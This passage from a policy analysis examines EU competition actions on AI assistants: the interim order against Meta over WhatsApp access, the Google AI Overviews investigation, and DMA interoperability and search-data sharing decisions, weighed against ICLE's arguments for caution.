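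In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, the Commission's competition chief, Ribera (2026), gave the same reason for acting early that Manne and Auer had criticised two years before. She said that authorities had sometimes moved too slowly in digital markets, letting dominant companies become entrenched, and that the market for AI assistants could tip before the investigation ended. She also promised to use interim measures again in similar circumstances.

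Meta said it would appeal. It called the order "regulatory overreach", as Chan reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies could now get for free a product that European businesses pay for. The Commission has since published its full decision. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fees had restored meaningful access. The main investigation is still open.

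This case comes closest to ICLE's fear. The Commission intervened in a young market without a final finding that Meta had broken the law, and its interim order could last until June 2029, a very long time in AI. The order also helps OpenAI, the market leader, against Meta, one of its largest challengers. It may discourage other companies from opening their platforms, because part of the Commission's case is that Meta closed a service it had previously opened to others.

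Under the order, Meta can still promote its own assistant to everyone on WhatsApp. The order does not drive Meta out of the competition to build AI, which is what Manne and Auer warned authorities might do to large platforms. It restores terms that Meta itself had chosen until a few months earlier. If the Commission turns out to be wrong, Meta will have lost some fees and carried some extra traffic. Had the Commission waited and Meta's ban proved illegal, small assistants that reach people mainly through WhatsApp might have closed by then.

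The most important factual question is therefore how much those assistants need WhatsApp. ChatGPT built its audience largely through its own website and app, so a ban would do it limited damage. A ready-made audience matters more to smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, which Ribera also mentioned. Meta's power in this case comes from its control of a route to users and has little to do with the data advantage that Manne and Auer spent most of their submission disputing.

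### Google and publishers

The Commission opened its investigation of Google in the same month as the one into Meta. It concerns two features of Google Search. AI Overviews puts summaries at the top of the search results, and AI Mode answers questions like a chatbot. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices*, the Commission is concerned that Google uses publishers' work for these features without paying them properly, and that publishers cannot refuse without losing their place in Google Search. It has a similar concern about Google training its models on YouTube videos. The European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* adds that Google may be giving itself privileged access to this content and putting rival developers at a disadvantage.

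In June 2026, Google announced that publishers would be able to opt out of its AI search features. The Commission then asked publishers whether they would do so, with replies due by 28 August. Their answers could determine the outcome of the case, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). At the end of October, five French publishing and digital marketing organisations announced a further complaint. Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026) described it as adding French evidence to the investigation. The organisations released no traffic figures, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much harm they have suffered. The Commission has not found that Google broke the law.

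This investigation is hard to call premature, because it began 21 months after the consultation closed, when AI Overviews already had well over a billion users, and the Commission has not imposed any restrictions while it gathers evidence. A remedy could still cause the kind of harm ICLE warned about. If many publishers opted out, Google's answers might get worse, and ChatGPT would then face a weaker competitor.

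The case also raises an issue about data that Manne and Auer did not consider. Kowalski and colleagues had reported that the price of licensed content was a serious obstacle for start-ups. If Google can use similar content without paying, because publishers are afraid to leave its search engine, it has an advantage that a rival could not gain through better engineering alone.

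## Should the Digital Markets Act cover AI?

The Commission used the DMA to open Android to rival AI services even though the law does not list generative AI as a core platform service. In the policy brief, Kowalski and colleagues had described two ways the DMA could reach AI. An AI company may itself become a gatekeeper if it offers a listed service, such as a search engine, and is large enough. Or a gatekeeper may build AI into a service the Commission has already designated, in which case the DMA's obligations in principle apply to the AI features too.

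ChatGPT is the most obvious candidate to qualify in its own right. In August 2026, the European Commission classed it as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law on online safety (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the DSA defines a search engine as a service that searches "in principle, all websites", and that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users. The DMA defines search engines very similarly, and that figure is well above its threshold for monthly users.

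The DSA decision does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper, though. OpenAI must assess risks and submit to audits, but it does not have to share data with competitors or open its product to them. The Commission would need a separate decision under the DMA to require that, which also depends on how many businesses use the service to reach customers.

Google's AI Overviews are part of Google Search, a designated service, so the DMA's rules for Google Search apply to them. Google's separate Gemini app is not designated. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists 23 designated services from seven companies, and none is a stand-alone AI assistant.

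The DMA covers some of Google's AI but not ChatGPT, the market leader. In comments to the French competition authority in early 2026, ICLE criticised this uneven treatment. The imbalance could justify extending the law to OpenAI or applying it more lightly to Google. ICLE warned against extending it while the technology and business models were unsettled.

### ICLE's warnings

Auer and Manne signed the March 2024 virtual worlds submission. It is unclear whether Auer helped write ICLE's 2025 and 2026 comments on the DMA, so they are best read as the organisation's position.

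In the virtual worlds submission, ICLE argued that existing law was probably sufficient and also defended closed platforms. A company that controls its platform can keep out dangerous apps and stop a badly written one from slowing the whole device. Many people choose the iPhone, which is more closed than Windows ever was. ICLE added that many closed platforms beat open rivals before becoming dominant, so an abuse of power cannot explain their early success.

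This is a good argument against treating openness as valuable in itself. But people who bought a phone in 2021 could hardly have considered how its maker would treat AI assistants that did not yet exist. A closed platform that won its customers fairly can also shut out competitors later.

ICLE compared early intervention to shooting at a moving target, and Meta's experience supports the comparison. Meta spent $13.7 billion on virtual worlds in 2022, but its virtual world stalled at around 300,000 active users, while Roblox, Fortnite and Minecraft each had at least 70 million. Rules written that year to stop Meta from dominating virtual worlds would have addressed a problem that did not occur.

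In 2025, the Commission asked for views on its first review of the DMA, including whether the list of core platform services should change. ICLE replied that adding "AI" would be a mistake because AI is not one market. A tool that analyzes X-rays does not compete with a model that predicts the shape of proteins, and neither competes with a chatbot. This is right, but it does not rule out adding a narrower category to the list.

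ICLE also opposed a category limited to generative AI services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It drew on the economist David Teece's argument that young industries try many designs before settling on a dominant one. ICLE argued that if the Commission wrote rules around today's chatbots, developers might stop experimenting with other features and designs. It preferred to leave AI to competition law, applied case by case.

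That risk is real, but adding a category to the list would not regulate every company in it. A start-up below the size thresholds would normally be free to experiment. The burden would fall mainly on companies like OpenAI, and ICLE's complaints about procedure matter for them. A company that meets the thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper and must "manifestly" call that presumption into question to avoid designation. ICLE says companies have fewer procedural rights than in merger or antitrust cases, although fines can reach 20% of worldwide turnover.

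### What earlier interventions achieved

ICLE's virtual worlds submission also cited past interventions to argue for caution. In 2004, the Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft sold 1,787 copies of that version, Windows XP N. Some years later, Microsoft agreed to show Windows users a "ballot box" of competing web browsers. It then stopped showing the screen to some users, and the Commission took months to notice. ICLE inferred that consumers did not care about either remedy.

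Windows XP N failed, but Microsoft charged the same price for it as for the full version, so buyers had little reason to choose it. Its sales are therefore weak evidence of whether people would use a better rival product. The missing browser ballot box is also ambiguous, because it may show only that the Commission was not checking. The Commission later fined Microsoft €561 million for the lapse.

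Newer evidence supports the other side. According to the European Commission's *DMA Review*, smaller browsers and search engines such as Aloha, Ecosia and DuckDuckGo gained users after the DMA required choice screens, and some reported significant growth in France and Germany. This evidence is weak too, because the companies reported the growth themselves and the Commission was assessing its own law. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues also suggests that a choice screen alone may change little.

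ICLE's other evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. It cites these studies:

- Jian Jia and colleagues found that, relative to the United States, the EU had 17.6% fewer weekly venture deals after the law took effect, and the average deal raised 39.6% less.
- Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that the law led about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to leave, and that the entry of new apps fell by half.
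- Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers a week after the law took effect, while concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect on advertising suppliers persisted.

These effects are large and show that a law can strengthen the companies it was partly meant to restrain. But the GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, and start-ups have fewer lawyers to deal with it. The DMA's obligations bind only gatekeepers, and many are meant to help smaller competitors, so the venture capital results are a poor guide to how the DMA would affect AI start-ups. ICLE itself acknowledges that privacy law differs from competition law and that other studies of the GDPR found mixed effects.

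### Opening Android

The Commission's case about Android is a more direct test of ICLE's warnings. The DMA requires Google to give other companies free access to the same Android features that its own services use. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this meant for AI, and in April it published draft measures. As the European Commission (2026) put it, the aim was to let competitors offer "deeply integrated AI experiences" alongside Gemini. The draft covered 13 features in four groups:

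- **Invocation.** Users could call up a rival assistant with a spoken phrase, as they can with "Hey Google", or by holding down the home button.
- **Context.** With the user's permission, the assistant could see the screen, use the microphone and search data that apps store on the phone.
- **Actions.** The assistant could operate other apps, for instance to book a taxi.
- **Resources.** Developers could run AI models on the phone's own processors and keep their assistants working in the background.

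A rival assistant needs all four, because one that responds to a spoken phrase but cannot see the screen or operate an app is a poor substitute for Gemini.

In its comments on the draft, ICLE disputed that Android was a crucial gateway for AI. The Commission had pointed out that around 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. ICLE replied that people mostly use AI on computers, and that Gemini had 813 million desktop sessions in October 2025 but only 369 million on mobile devices. These figures date from before assistants could do much on a phone, so they are weak evidence of how people would use one that can book taxis and answer messages for them.

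ICLE's second objection was that the measures could weaken competition between AI companies. It put ChatGPT's share of chatbot use in the EU at roughly 70% in April 2026, which makes Google the challenger. One of Google's main advantages is its ability to build Gemini deeply into Android. ICLE argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic get the same access, Google loses a way to stand out and the leaders become stronger. It made the same argument about the WhatsApp case.

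This is a serious point, since large AI companies could use the new access fastest. But Google can keep all of Gemini's features on Android and loses only the exclusive use of them. It also still has Google Search, Gmail and its own chips. Consumers could lose if sharing the Android features made Google much less willing to invest in them, but ICLE offers no evidence of how large that effect would be. The makers of smaller assistants would benefit too, and they cannot build a phone operating system to compete with Google's.

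ICLE's third objection, about security, is its best. An app that can listen through the microphone, read data from other apps and operate them could steal passwords or make unauthorised payments. Under the draft, Google could restrict access only with "objective and verifiable evidence" of a risk, and any restriction had to apply to Google's own services too. Such evidence is hard to produce for a new type of attack before it happens. ICLE feared that Google would have to either accept the danger or remove useful features from Gemini.

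The Commission adopted its final decision on 16 July 2026, giving Google more control than the April proposal had. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission kept 12 of the 13 features but restricted five of them to assistants that pass a certification process. (The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* puts the number of features at 11.) The five restricted features include access to data stored by apps and the ability to operate other apps. Google will run the certification process or appoint someone to do it, and can suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence that the assistant is endangering users.

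These changes answer part of ICLE's objection, though there is no sign that ICLE caused them. They also create the opposite danger, because Google can now help decide which of its competitors are safe enough to use Android's most valuable features. Wolters Kluwer points out that the Commission had refused Apple similar discretion in an earlier decision about the iPhone. Some conditions, such as a requirement that an assistant have "advanced reasoning capabilities", are also vague, which will make unfair refusals hard to detect.

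The changes will also arrive later than the Commission first planned, as the draft set deadlines in early 2027. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says that users will begin to benefit in July 2027, while Wolters Kluwer gives a deadline of August 2027 for most features and August 2028 for spoken activation. ICLE's description of the market as a moving target is fair, given that a rule takes two years to come into force.

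### Sharing Google's search data

On the same day, the Commission specified how Google must share search data with other search engines. From January 2027, Google must offer them anonymised versions of the data it uses to improve its own search results, at a price set by a formula. The Commission says AI chatbots that offer search can also receive the data, although Google may first check whether a recipient poses serious security or privacy risks.

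In Hagiu and Wright's model of companies that learn from data, sharing data benefits consumers when one company is far ahead, because it makes the weaker company a more serious competitor. When the companies are evenly matched, sharing harms consumers because it weakens their incentive to compete for new customers.

Suppose the data from one extra customer will earn a company €5 in future profit. Two equal rivals will each be willing to cut their price by up to €5 to win that customer. If both receive the data no matter who wins the customer, neither has that reason to offer a discount. A company far ahead of its rivals faces less pressure to cut its price, so its customers gain more from a stronger competitor than they lose in discounts.

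Google is far ahead in search, so the model supports making it share data with small search engines. In chatbots, if OpenAI had the large lead that ICLE described, and that lead came from accumulated learning, the model would support making OpenAI share data with Google, Meta and smaller developers. It would give no reason to send Google's data to OpenAI. The Commission's decision could allow this transfer because ChatGPT is both a small competitor in search and the leader in chatbots.

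This weakens a blanket objection to mandatory sharing, but it does not show that OpenAI should share its data. A company can win a large share of users through a well-known brand as well as through better learning. If the models are about equally good, sharing could reduce the effort companies put into winning users. And if data matters as little as Manne and Auer argue, sharing it would do little good or harm.

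Google has challenged both July decisions in court. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened specification proceeding to assist Google* dates the Android challenge to 28 September 2026. Google cited privacy concerns, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported that Google also argues that Android is already open to other services and that the search order lacks adequate safeguards and user consent. An appeal does not automatically suspend the decisions.

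### The case for going further

Critics on the other side think the DMA does too little about AI. Open Future, a European policy group, accepted in *Our submission to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2025) that the law already covers AI inside designated services, but asked the Commission to go further. It wanted foundation models to become a core platform service, gatekeepers to open their training data to others, and users to be able to move their data between AI services.

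Listing foundation models in the DMA would help close the gap between Google and OpenAI. Thousands of businesses build products on a few companies' models, and one of those companies could one day raise its prices or cut off a customer that had become a competitor. But the DMA's existing rules suit services that connect businesses with consumers, such as app stores. A foundation model is often a component of another company's product, so legislators would probably have to write new obligations for it.

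Allowing users to move their data between services is a more modest proposal and easier to defend. A chatbot that remembers a user's projects and preferences becomes harder to leave, even if a competitor's model is better. Letting people take that history with them would make switching easier without giving every competitor every user's data.

The Brussels economic think tank Bruegel (2026) argues for rules on phones because most people carry only one, so an AI company that cannot work properly on that phone cannot fully serve its owner. Bruegel also argues that the DMA is faster than competition law, which can take a decade to produce a remedy. That is often true, but competition law was faster in the WhatsApp case because the Commission used interim measures, whereas Android users must wait until 2027 for changes under the DMA. The WhatsApp case supports ICLE's preference for competition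 law, although ICLE objected to that intervention too.

The Commission finished its review in April 2026, concluding that the DMA "remains fit for purpose" and proposing no revision. The Open Markets Institute called this a missed opportunity to deal with AI and cloud computing. ICLE got what it wanted on the list of core platform services, at least for now, though the Commission did not take all of its advice.

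But the Commission also said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, a category the DMA has included from the start. It could therefore bring ChatGPT or the Gemini app under the law without asking legislators to add AI to the list. This would avoid ICLE's objection that "AI" is too broad a category, but not its objection that chatbots are still changing too quickly to regulate. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced that it had designated any stand-alone AI service under the DMA.
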